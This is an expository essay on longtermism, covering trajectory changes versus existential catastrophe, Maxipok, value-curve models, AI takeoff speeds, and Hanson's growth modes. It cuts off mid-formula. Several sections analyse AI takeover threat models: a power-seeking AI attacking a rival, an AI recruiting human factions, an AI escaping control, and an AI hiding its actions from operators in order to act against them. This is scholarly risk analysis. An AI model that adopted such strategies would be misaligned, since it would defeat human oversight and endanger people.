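# Gradual and Sudden Changes to the Long-Run Future When Many Economic Actors Bring In Advanced AI

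## What counts as a change of trajectory, and how it compares with a catastrophe

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the distant future deserve great moral weight, because the future could contain far more people, and far more of whatever makes life good, than the present does. Many longtermists want to concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction and any other event that would permanently destroy most of what humanity could achieve. Critics of this focus reply that a civilisation can survive and still turn out much worse or better than it might have, and that people alive today have some influence over which happens.

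This disagreement matters for artificial intelligence. A single AI system might outgrow all its rivals and determine the future alone, for good or ill, which suggests a disaster that either happens or does not. Advanced AI may instead arrive through many economic actors, such as competing firms, states, the people who own the machines, and perhaps AI systems that trade on their own account. Outcomes could then differ by degree, in how much wealth, power and influence each actor ends up with. It is an open question whether such differences would matter in the very long run or fade, as most past quarrels have.

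The philosopher Nick Bostrom's general term for the one-system extreme is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of the world under it. A dominant AI would qualify, and so would a tyranny or a democratic world government with enough power. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest.

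### Trajectories and what changes them

In 2013 another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, published a critique of the case for putting existential risk above everything else. He used "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the world's future will unfold. A trajectory is like a set of graphs that plot, over time, how rich and happy people are, what technology they have and how well things are going overall.

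Most good deeds leave that last graph nearly unchanged in the long run. Curing a child's blindness has what Beckstead called proximate benefits, the near-term, predictable ones that people usually think of. It may also speed up development a little if the child grows up to contribute to her country's economy. A trajectory change is a lasting change in the shape of the curve. If Thomas Edison had never invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the most obvious benefit of his work was that electric light arrived sooner. The United States Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because its drafters could easily have written something different and it is hard to amend.

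Social scientists call this path dependence, which means that a later state depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently, and is now difficult to change. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which suited the makers of typewriters and survives because so many people learned it. Beckstead had in mind much longer-lasting effects, and was most interested in values and social norms. Later generations can usually fix a practical problem they inherit, but if the values they inherit have changed, they may not agree that there is a problem.

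Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, and the loss of a much-loved species of dolphin as a very small one. The dispute is about the cases between these two, so here "trajectory change" means only a lasting change in how good the future is that falls short of existential catastrophe.

### Where catastrophe begins

A change can be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, rather than a mere change of trajectory, even if humanity survives. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists survivable disasters that would be about as bad as extinction. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small population might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the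 number of people the Earth can support. Bostrom's definition covers these cases because it includes any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future, as well as premature extinction.

The word "potential" causes trouble if it means the value of the best future still possible. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so on that reading humanity has lost none of its potential, which cannot be right. But the expected value of the future, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, has collapsed. Greaves ends up close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that expected value.

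She also considers adding the condition that the change be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people in the 21st century and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The harm could be as large as that of extinction, yet civilisation would afterwards follow the same course as it would have without the sadist.

Greaves would accept 90% as the threshold for losing a "large fraction" of expected value, and finds 50% reasonable too. An event that leaves humanity with 40% of the value it could previously expect is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but a very bad change of trajectory if the threshold is 90%. Part of the disagreement over which of the two deserves attention is therefore about where to draw a line on a single scale, and a low enough threshold would count most serious trajectory changes as existential catastrophes.

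*Discussion Thread* (2025) is an online debate on whether the next person or dollar should go to preventing extinction or to raising the value of futures in which intelligent life survives. In it, Peter Wildeford doubted that the contrast is as clear as people think, because literal extinction is very hard to bring about and much catastrophic risk does not involve it.

### Beckstead and Bostrom in 2013

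Bostrom had proposed a rule of thumb for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. He called it Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead reconstructed the reasoning behind the rule, the "astronomical waste" argument, in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically great.
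2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great as well.
3. If so, what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some present actions would reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. Given steps 3 and 4, the best thing to do depends primarily on how actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore the best thing to do depends primarily on that.

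Beckstead disputed step 5 of the argument, not its claim about the size of the future. Reducing existential risk is one way to raise the long-term value of the future, but the argument doesn't compare it with other ways. Preventing extinction would clearly be better than adjusting social norms so that the future goes one millionth better. But an extra hour of work may do more good on the smaller problem, depending on how many people already work on each problem and how much more they could achieve with extra help.

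He repaired the argument by replacing existential risk with effects on the development trajectory in the last three steps. The new conclusion gives less guidance but is harder to deny, because preventing a catastrophe is one way of changing the trajectory.

People can make specific plans, such as deflecting an asteroid, for specific risks. Lasting improvements in values or institutions are much harder to foresee, and nobody could have predicted the long-run effects of the life of Jesus, for example. Beckstead took this difficulty as a reason to favour broad measures, such as better education and better political systems, though he did not think it settled the matter.

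Bostrom replied in an e-mail that Beckstead published with his post. He wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until one is left with "do what is best" and "perfect sterility". He also argued that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since being stuck forever in a radically suboptimal state is one. Finally, he noted that Maxipok is neutral between direct and indirect ways of reducing existential risk, so its supporters could favour broad measures too.

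Bostrom then wrote a passage that the later argument depends on, and that MacAskill and Assadi (2026), two recent critics of Maxipok, quote in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk most helpful where the futures we can expect divide "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the excellent and the terrible. He thought it less useful if many scenarios are about equally plausible and "vary continuously in the degree to which the trajectory is good", in which case we need a more complicated calculation.

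Bostrom leaned towards the sharp division because extinction is close to all or nothing, and because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time, wherever they started. He conceded, however, that in a certain class of scenarios global values and coordination might vary by degree, and might affect the long-term outcome by corresponding degrees. Beckstead agreed that this was the crux. He thought the astronomical waste argument alone could not justify putting existential risk first without high confidence that surviving civilisations converge on something near the best. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also replied to Beckstead, arguing from the case of a single dominant system.

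MacAskill and Assadi have since named Bostrom's two-category assumption Dichotomy. In their strict version, possible futures cluster at near-zero value and at very high value, with little in between, whatever we do. Bostrom and Beckstead disagreed about how likely something like this was, but they agreed that Maxipok is an incomplete guide if surviving futures instead vary widely in value and present choices can influence where in that range they fall.

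### Three things that "continuous" can mean

Discussions of gradual and sudden change often conflate three properties, none of which implies another. The process can be slow. The possible outcomes can differ in value by degrees, with many between worthless and excellent. And the outcome can respond smoothly to present choices, so that a little more effort makes a little more difference. Bostrom's reply covered the last two properties but not speed.

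A slow process can have an all-or-nothing outcome. MacAskill and Assadi count it as an existential catastrophe if evolutionary processes irrevocably erode everything of value, and such erosion could be slow. Greaves's climate case is similar. The point of no return may even pass unnoticed. In Greaves's thought experiment Secret lock-in, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and people organise a resistance and rationally hope to win. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. This also fits the general definition of lock-in as entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that discovering the truth later would only provide evidence of it. Daily life under the regime could keep changing in small ways for centuries after the prospects of recovery had gone.

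A sudden change, on the other hand, can lead to almost any outcome. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if somebody seized power and founded a global regime that never fell, the resulting society could lie anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Such a regime would be a singleton, so having one power in charge does not by itself produce two clusters of outcomes. A multipolar world does not guarantee a graded range of outcomes either, since any one of many armed groups might be able to kill everyone.

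Smooth response is the trickiest of the three. Even when the possible outcomes are graded, the response can be very jerky. For example, suppose an assembly must adopt a charter for settling space. The possible charters range evenly from dreadful to excellent, but the chair's draft passes unless a majority backs a particular rival. A campaign that raises support for the rival from 20% to 40% doesn't change which charter passes, but one that raises it from 49% to 51% does.

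Now suppose the world has only two possible outcomes, extinction worth 0 and a flourishing future worth 100. A research programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% raises the expected value from 80 to 81, and half as much progress would raise it by half a point. Expected value changes smoothly even though there are only two outcomes, so the fact that small efforts have small expected effects is no evidence for or against Maxipok. The case for Maxipok depends on whether those efforts can also change the value of the future given that humanity survives.

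### Splitting the value of an action in two

MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which one simply wastes the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action x. Kx is the expected value of the future if one takes x and no existential catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same two quantities for the baseline. If a future after catastrophe counts as zero, the action has an expected value of Px × Kx and the baseline one of Pb × Kb. The difference between them is:

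**change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)**

Multiplying out confirms this, because the two PxKb terms cancel. MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact, the part that comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, the part that comes from making a surviving future better or worse.

In their example, Strong World Government, reducing the risk of a catastrophe means accepting a worse trajectory. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to unite under a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But uniting also reduces cultural and moral diversity and permanently increases authoritarian control, which together lower the value of civilisation by 5%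 at all future times.

If Kb is 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The sum is −0.04, so the world government makes the future worse in expectation, even though Maxipok implies choosing it.

The government is the worse option here because the 5% loss of value is larger than the 1% risk it removes. If the two were equal, at either 5% or 1%, the options would be equally good, and if the risk were larger, the government would be better. MacAskill and Assadi stipulated both figures, so the example proves that Maxipok can recommend the worse option, but not how often it would.

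How the total divides between survival and quality is partly a matter of convention. The formula multiplies the change in the chance of survival by the old quality of the future, Kb, and the change in quality by the new chance of survival, Px. Using the new quality and the old chance of survival instead gives 0.0095 and −0.0495 in the example, with the same total of −0.04. The split also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Lowering this threshold moves some bad but not worthless futures from the surviving group to the catastrophic one, so counting catastrophic futures as zero becomes a cruder approximation.

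In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a shorter online version of the argument, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that Maxipok is a heuristic, and so neither true nor false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He thought it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics that people might reasonably have adopted, rather than by whether a counterexample refutes it. He distinguished it from "strong maxipok", the claim that pretty much everyone who wants to promote the good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. That claim can be false, and he had argued against it himself. Before discarding the heuristic, however, he wanted practical guidelines for finding something better, which a proof that better actions exist does not supply.

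He has a point. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. That claim can be false even if the rule of thumb is still a decent one for most people on most days.

Another reader of *Against Maxipok* worried about coordination. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on a decision that locks in particular values, or even a particular procedure for making decisions. Easier agreement is an advantage of Maxipok, but a smaller one than it seems, because an agreement to avoid extinction may need an institution to enforce it, and in Strong World Government that institution causes the lasting damage.

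### The area under the curve

The decomposition treats the value of a surviving future as a single number. What might raise or lower that number depends on how value accumulates over time. Toby Ord plots this in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter written for the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*, by reducing Beckstead's stack of graphs to one. The vertical axis shows v(t), the value of humanity at time t, in units of value per year, and the horizontal axis runs from the present, at 0, to the end of humanity, at τ. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals its average height v̄ multiplied by its duration τ. The value of an intervention is the area between the old curve and the new one.

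This works only if value can be roughly added up and each portion of it can be assigned to a particular time. Many moral theories fit, including classical utilitarianism, on which the height of the curve would be total happiness minus total suffering at that moment. A theory based on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not fit, because one cannot value each period separately and then add up the results. Ord also does not discount later value merely for being later, and he leaves aside any part of morality unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules.

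He then studies four idealised changes. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so humanity reaches every level δt years earlier. A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally by a factor γ. If γ is 1.01, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain lifts the curve by a fixed amount δv at every time. An enhancement multiplies the curve's height by a factor γ, so a γ of 1.01 makes the future 1% better at every moment.

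| Change | New curve | Added value if the end date stays fixed | Added value if the end date moves with progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + δt) | about (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt | about −v(0) × δt |
| Speed-up | v(γt) | about (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | v(t) + δv | δv × τ | the same |
| Enhancement | γ × v(t) | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | the same |

The value of an advancement or speed-up depends on whether it also brings humanity's end closer. If something outside human control sets the end date, such as the sun burning out, an advancement replaces a stretch of time at today's level with an equal stretch at the final level, which is good if things improve. But if progress itself causes the end, through some dangerous technology, faster progress makes the end come sooner and only removes time that was worth having. Ord adds that real progress is uneven, and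 that progress in areas such as defensive technology could still help by lowering the risk.

As an invented example, suppose humanity lasts another million years, and a year is worth 1 unit today and 10 units both on average and at the end. The whole future is then worth 10 million units. A one-year advancement with a fixed end date adds 9 units, while a 1% enhancement adds 100,000. The gap widens as the future gets longer, because the benefit of an enhancement grows with both the duration of the future and its average value per year, while the benefit of an advancement doesn't depend on duration.

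The value of reducing existential risk scales in the same way as the value of an enhancement. Ord models the risk as a single gamble at the start, after which humanity either loses practically everything or continues along the curve. If a project raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, it multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, which is the same gain as a 1.25% enhancement.

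A lasting 1% improvement adds value only if humanity survives. With an 80% chance of survival, it adds 0.80 × 1%, or 0.8%, of the full value of the future. Raising the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points, from 80% to 80.8%, adds the same amount. With Kb at 1, MacAskill and Assadi's formula also gives equal values, 0.008 for both the existential impact of the extra survival and the trajectory impact of the improvement.

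This exchange rate depends on how dangerous the present is. A lasting 1% improvement is worth as much as a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of survival if that chance is 20%, and 0.99 points if it is 99%, which is nearly as much as removing all the remaining risk. People who think catastrophe is likely therefore have a reason besides urgency to favour preventing it, since their improvements to the surviving future would probably go to waste. The figures change little if a catastrophic future has some value. Ord takes a tenth of V to be about the most that could remain after an existential catastrophe, and in that case the benefit of a higher chance of survival shrinks by only 10%.

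The harder condition is contingency, which means that an enhancement counts in full only if the same improvement would never have happened otherwise. A cure that someone else would have found thirty years later is worth thirty years of better health, however long humanity lasts. Many famous turning points look weak by this standard. Agriculture, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Existential catastrophes meet the condition almost automatically because they are irreversible by definition, and Ord considers this part of why reducing existential risk is so important.

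He expects the enhancements that best survive the objection to involve lock-in. If the values that guide humanity become fixed at some date, improving them before then could have a lasting effect. If someone claims that the long-run future depends on how wealth and power are spread among the firms, states and AI systems of the coming decades, they also have to explain what would stop later generations from redistributing both.

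## One dominant system: the argument for a threshold

In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Yudkowsky worried that the critique was too abstract. His case for working on AI rested on both the size of the future and concrete claims about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. If those claims are right, almost nothing about the present matters in the long run except whether the first superintelligence has acceptable goals.

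### Yudkowsky's pass-or-fail test

The argument starts from the claim that an advanced AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to keep its goals, because a successor with different goals would work against them. Once the system is advanced enough, its goals stay fixed and people can no longer correct a mistake. Events before that point therefore matter enormously, but only through their effect on the goals.

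Yudkowsky also assumed that the system would become a singleton, powerful enough to correct any "bad inertia" left over from earlier history. A well-meaning singleton can fix a corrupt legal system or a lopsided distribution of wealth that it inherits, and it can remove the other threats to humanity's survival. The institutions and norms that Beckstead hoped to improve would then have little lasting effect.

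Yudkowsky also thought that acceptable goals would all lead to roughly equally good futures. He expected programmers to give the AI a way of working out what is good, which he called indirect normativity, rather than write down a moral code. His own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. If programmers were decent enough to attempt such a design, being slightly kinder or wiser would hardly improve the outcome.

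Yudkowsky thought that value falls very fast below that standard. He argued that value is fragile because human values have many parts, and a superintelligence that pursued a version with one part missing could produce a future with almost nothing worth having. He expected small mistakes at the scale on which a superintelligence acts to kill everyone, rather than lead to the flawed utopias people like to imagine from fiction.

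This makes the long-run future a pass-or-fail test, which we pass only if somebody builds an AI with acceptable goals before an event makes that permanently impossible. That event would most likely be the arrival of a self-improving AI with the wrong goals, but it could also be a war fought with nanotechnology. In MacAskill and Assadi's formula, the expected value of a surviving future is about the same whatever one does, so Kx equals Kb and the trajectory impact is zero. One can only change the chance of passing. Yudkowsky therefore had little patience with plans to ensure that Western democracies build the first advanced AI, because builders' good intentions do not automatically give an AI good goals.

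The argument requires a singleton. If several superintelligences with different goals hold power, none can correct what the others have inherited, and the shares they start with might last. The proviso that the programmers are decent also matters. Someone who knew how to control a superintelligence and used it to carry out his own wishes would not be attempting indirect normativity, and the resulting future could be anything from dreadful to quite good. Yudkowsky could largely ignore this case because he expected most of the danger to come from technical failure, but the case matters more the easier AI turns out to be to control.

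Beckstead replied that he had criticised the general argument from astronomical waste, not the case for AI safety, which depends on many details he had not tried to assess. He agreed that thresholds might matter, certainly for extinction and perhaps for AIs of the kind Yudkowsky described. But he thought other futures were also real possibilities, such as Robin Hanson's scenario of a competitive economy of emulated human brains, other decentralised arrangements of markets or democracies, and scenarios nobody has thought of yet. More continuous changes of trajectory could matter a great deal in those futures.

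This answer denies that a singleton is certain, but does not dispute Yudkowsky's reasoning about one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that one dominant system erases all earlier differences, and a 30% chance of a decentralised world in which they last. If both futures are equally valuable, a lasting 1% improvement to the decentralised one is worth 0.3% of the future's expected value. The chance of a singleton therefore reduces the value of the improvement by 70%, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires it to be reduced to zero.

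Yudkowsky replied that, in practice, as long as at least one effort to reduce existential risk beats the broad alternatives, one can compare all projects by their effect on existential risk alone. On Beckstead's view, this shortcut leaves out the projects' side effects on the quality of the future, which also count.

Another participant, Luke Muehlhauser, was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He first wrote that a "machine superintelligence singleton" was largely inevitable. When readers asked why there would be only one, he mentioned a draft of Bostrom's next book. He then deleted the word "singleton" because he thought his point held without it, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being a singleton.

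### From takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would get one.

Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. During the takeoff, the system reaches a crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. If the takeoff is very fast, the leading project finishes before its nearest rival has begun its own, and even a few months as the only superintelligence might be enough time to stop every competitor. A leader that uses its advantage this way becomes a singleton.

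Bostrom thought that growth would probably be exponential after the crossover, and that this made a decisive advantage more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast". As an invented example, suppose one project is six months behind another on the same growth path. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 64 times as capable.

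In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader therefore could not pull far ahead until it stopped depending on everyone else.

The group also discussed how large a lead a team would need to dominate the world. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another member objected that the team might only need to overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could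 steal what it did not produce. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, so a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it was unexpected.

There are two imperfect historical precedents. One member cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others answered that European diseases had helped and that many local rebels had joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could recruit human factions too, and might take over by advising one side in a war. The other precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States might have used it to dominate the world in 1945 if it had been willing to attack Soviet cities,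 but the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have taken over the same way. These cases make a sudden conquest by a technologically superior minority believable, but in both the minority needed allies or a great power behind it.

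### The gradualist reply

Hanson, an economist, argued the opposing view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog. He expects intelligence to be messy, with many parts that different people improve separately, so he doubts that advanced AI will be a discrete product that one team invents at a particular time and place. If he is right, a team that discovers a better part gains a modest advantage but still relies on others for the rest, and Bostrom's scenario, in which the leading project has a whole superintelligence to itself, would not occur.

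Christiano took up some of these arguments in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the later debate. He rejects the idea that the leader can jump from ordinary to overwhelming power while the rest of the world stays much the same. His argument does not depend on Hanson's view of intelligence.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any past growth in the world economy, and Christiano expected the most dangerous part of it to last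 only a few years.

Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somewhat worse AI will come first, and that it will have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power. He concluded that by the time anybody builds a superintelligence, weaker systems will have transformed the economy, and the builder's rivals will have powerful AI of their own. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

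Yudkowsky replied that there would be precursors, but that their effects would not be proportional to their technical quality (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it reached criticality, but it was useless as a power source during that hour. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. A small gain in ability can also cause a sudden change in an AI's behaviour, because an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act against them.

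Yudkowsky also objected to measuring the takeoff by economic output, because regulation and bureaucracy may keep advanced AI out of most of the economy until it is powerful enough to get round them. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until, quite suddenly, everyone died. If he is right, Christiano's four-year doubling will never come, and the absence of an economic boom would not be a reason to feel safe.

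Much of the dispute was about chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have no science and almost no technology. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability, since brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans also let people build nuclear power stations. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological skill, while AI developers will select their systems for usefulness at every stage and so will probably improve that usefulness steadily.

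The human case shows that such a leap is possible, but it is only one case, and the process behind it was very different from industrial research. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, so the disagreement is about probabilities.

A slow takeoff would not rule out a singleton either. Christiano's test concerns the total size of the economy, and one firm could own most of the systems that make it double. Even a slow takeoff may also be fast enough to leave rivals far behind. Tom Davidson has modelled a continuous takeoff based on how much computing power AI needs. Another Astral Codex Ten post, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, reports that he predicts about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. On that schedule, a rival two years behind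 would be one year into the three-year transition when the leader finished it.

### Attack, defence and the rival's lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, try to work out when a leader would succeed in removing its rival. They imagine two AI systems that seek power and can improve themselves. The first attacks as soon as it can, the second prepares a defence as soon as it can, and the attack succeeds if and only if the defence is not yet ready.

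Four lengths of time describe the race. Takeoff time, TT, is how long a system needs before it is free to act and able to plan an attack or defence. Lag time, LT, is how much later the second system begins its takeoff. Attack time, AT, and defence time, DT, are how long each system then needs to carry out its plan. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT and the defence at LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

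**AT < LT + DT**

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out because the two systems are assumed to take equally long to take off. This seems to contradict Bostrom, for whom a fast takeoff was the main reason to expect a singleton. Speed may still matter, but only through its effect on the other quantities. If the second system takes longer to take off, the extra time adds to its lag. A fast takeoff could also shorten the attack by making the leader far more capable than its target.

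The defender is at a disadvantage because it must make up its lag as well as match the attacker's speed. If AT is 100 days, DT is 50 and LT is 51, the attack comes one day before the defence is ready. If both systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126. With the original resources, cutting the lag from 51 days to 49 would also save the defender. A two-day difference in lag can therefore decide whether one system or two will shape the future, even though the quantities vary smoothly.

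Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. For someone who expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days each, they suggest figures that add up to at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. If the attack takes about 30 days, the lag is about 15 and the defence about 3, with a few days' uncertainty, the chance falls to roughly 0.3%.

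They give some reason to think that attack is faster than defence, at least in cyberwarfare. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. With far greater resources, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage. Developers could also look for flaws before releasing a system, which would give its defence a head start. In Christiano's world, weaker AI would have been helping people do this for years.

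In a more realistic version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by it. Let p be its estimated chance of victory. It attacks if

**p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(no attack)**

where U is the value it places on each outcome. If victory is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and leaving the rival alone 60, it needs a chance of victory above 60%. If leaving the rival alone is worth only 10, a chance above 10% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would usually be worth far more than the alternatives, so they expect attacks unless failure carries a heavy penalty. Trade could supply one. Systems that are good at different things profit from exchange, and a failed attacker might lose its trading partners.

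The model leaves out much that matters in a world of many actors. It has a single round with no bargaining, and the leader and its rival know who is ahead. It includes only two systems, and no human armies or governments. A "multipolar" result means that the rival survived the first attack, which does not show that it will survive for centuries.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer multipolar outcomes. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of having values in line with humanity's. If a single system dominates, there is a 10% chance that all the power goes to a system with such values and a 90% chance that none does. With a large number of systems, the average share of power held by systems with such values is still 10%, but about a tenth of the systems will have them, and people might keep some influence through alliances even as a minority. This argument assumes that the systems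 differ from one another. If developers all use similar methods, their systems' values may be right or wrong together, and having many systems gives little protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that persistent war between AI systems could be worse for humanity than the gamble on a single dominant system.

### What a close race among developers can show

Evidence about today's AI industry bears most directly on lag. If different developers often take the lead, and downloadable models soon match the best closed ones, no developer stays far ahead for long. That counts against the simplest route to a singleton, in which one project is years ahead of the others.

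But whether a lag is short or long depends on how quickly an attack or a defence can be carried out. Suppose the second-best developer is three months behind. If an attack takes a week, the leader wins even if the rival could defend itself instantly once it had a comparable system. If an attack takes a year and a defence takes six months, the rival's defence is ready after nine months, three months before the attack is complete. Rankings of current models don't measure how long an attack or a defence would take. They may also understate the lag, since a developer can use a stronger system internally before selling it. If progress accelerates, a constant lag in months also becomes a growing gap in capability.

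Better AI speeds up AI research, but further improvements may also become harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends partly on whether the extra research makes up for the growing difficulty. Evidence that it does not would weaken the case for a fast takeoff. But if it came from laboratories where people still did or directed much of the work, it would be weaker evidence about what happens after Bostrom's crossover. Extending present trends makes more sense on the gradualists' view than on Yudkowsky's, because he expects the important change to come when a system crosses a threshold that its predecessors did not reach.

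Politics could also produce a singleton from a close race. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of exploring decentralised alternatives, observes that most plausible scenarios in which advanced AI arrives within a few years lean towards a single centre of power. In some, an AI escapes control, but in others laboratories work closely with a government or are nationalised. Such a merger needs no technical leap, and the number of competitors beforehand does not show how likely it is. The essay also warns that rival powers might launch a catastrophic attack if they believed that one project was about to take over, and a mistaken belief could be enough to trigger one.

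## Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Beckstead mentioned one decentralised future by name, Robin Hanson's. In it, machines with humanlike minds do almost all the work, yet they earn wages, join firms and live in cities. Hanson described this world at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). His forecast of how fast its economy would grow goes back to an earlier paper on economic history.

### Three modes of growth

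In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to an estimate of total world output over two million years. Most of the estimate came from the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred early output from population because most people in the past lived near subsistence. In Hanson's interpretation, the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for long periods, which he called growth modes. Very rarely, a new and much faster-growing sector becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

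His preferred version has three modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

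If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision is misleading because history contains only two changes of economic growth mode, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third ratio compares world output with the size of animal brains, and Hanson admitted that the two are not directly comparable. His other version adds up four exponential curves, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. It gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years, close to the range of one month to four years he gave in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work.

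Hanson also tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. The true figure was 37-fold. The four-curve version therefore did better on this test, although its forecast of the future is much vaguer.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also comes from the fit, not from observation. When Hanson wrote, the economy doubled roughly every 15 years. He explained the gap with a formula that allows a changeover to be sharp or smooth. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

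**(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)**

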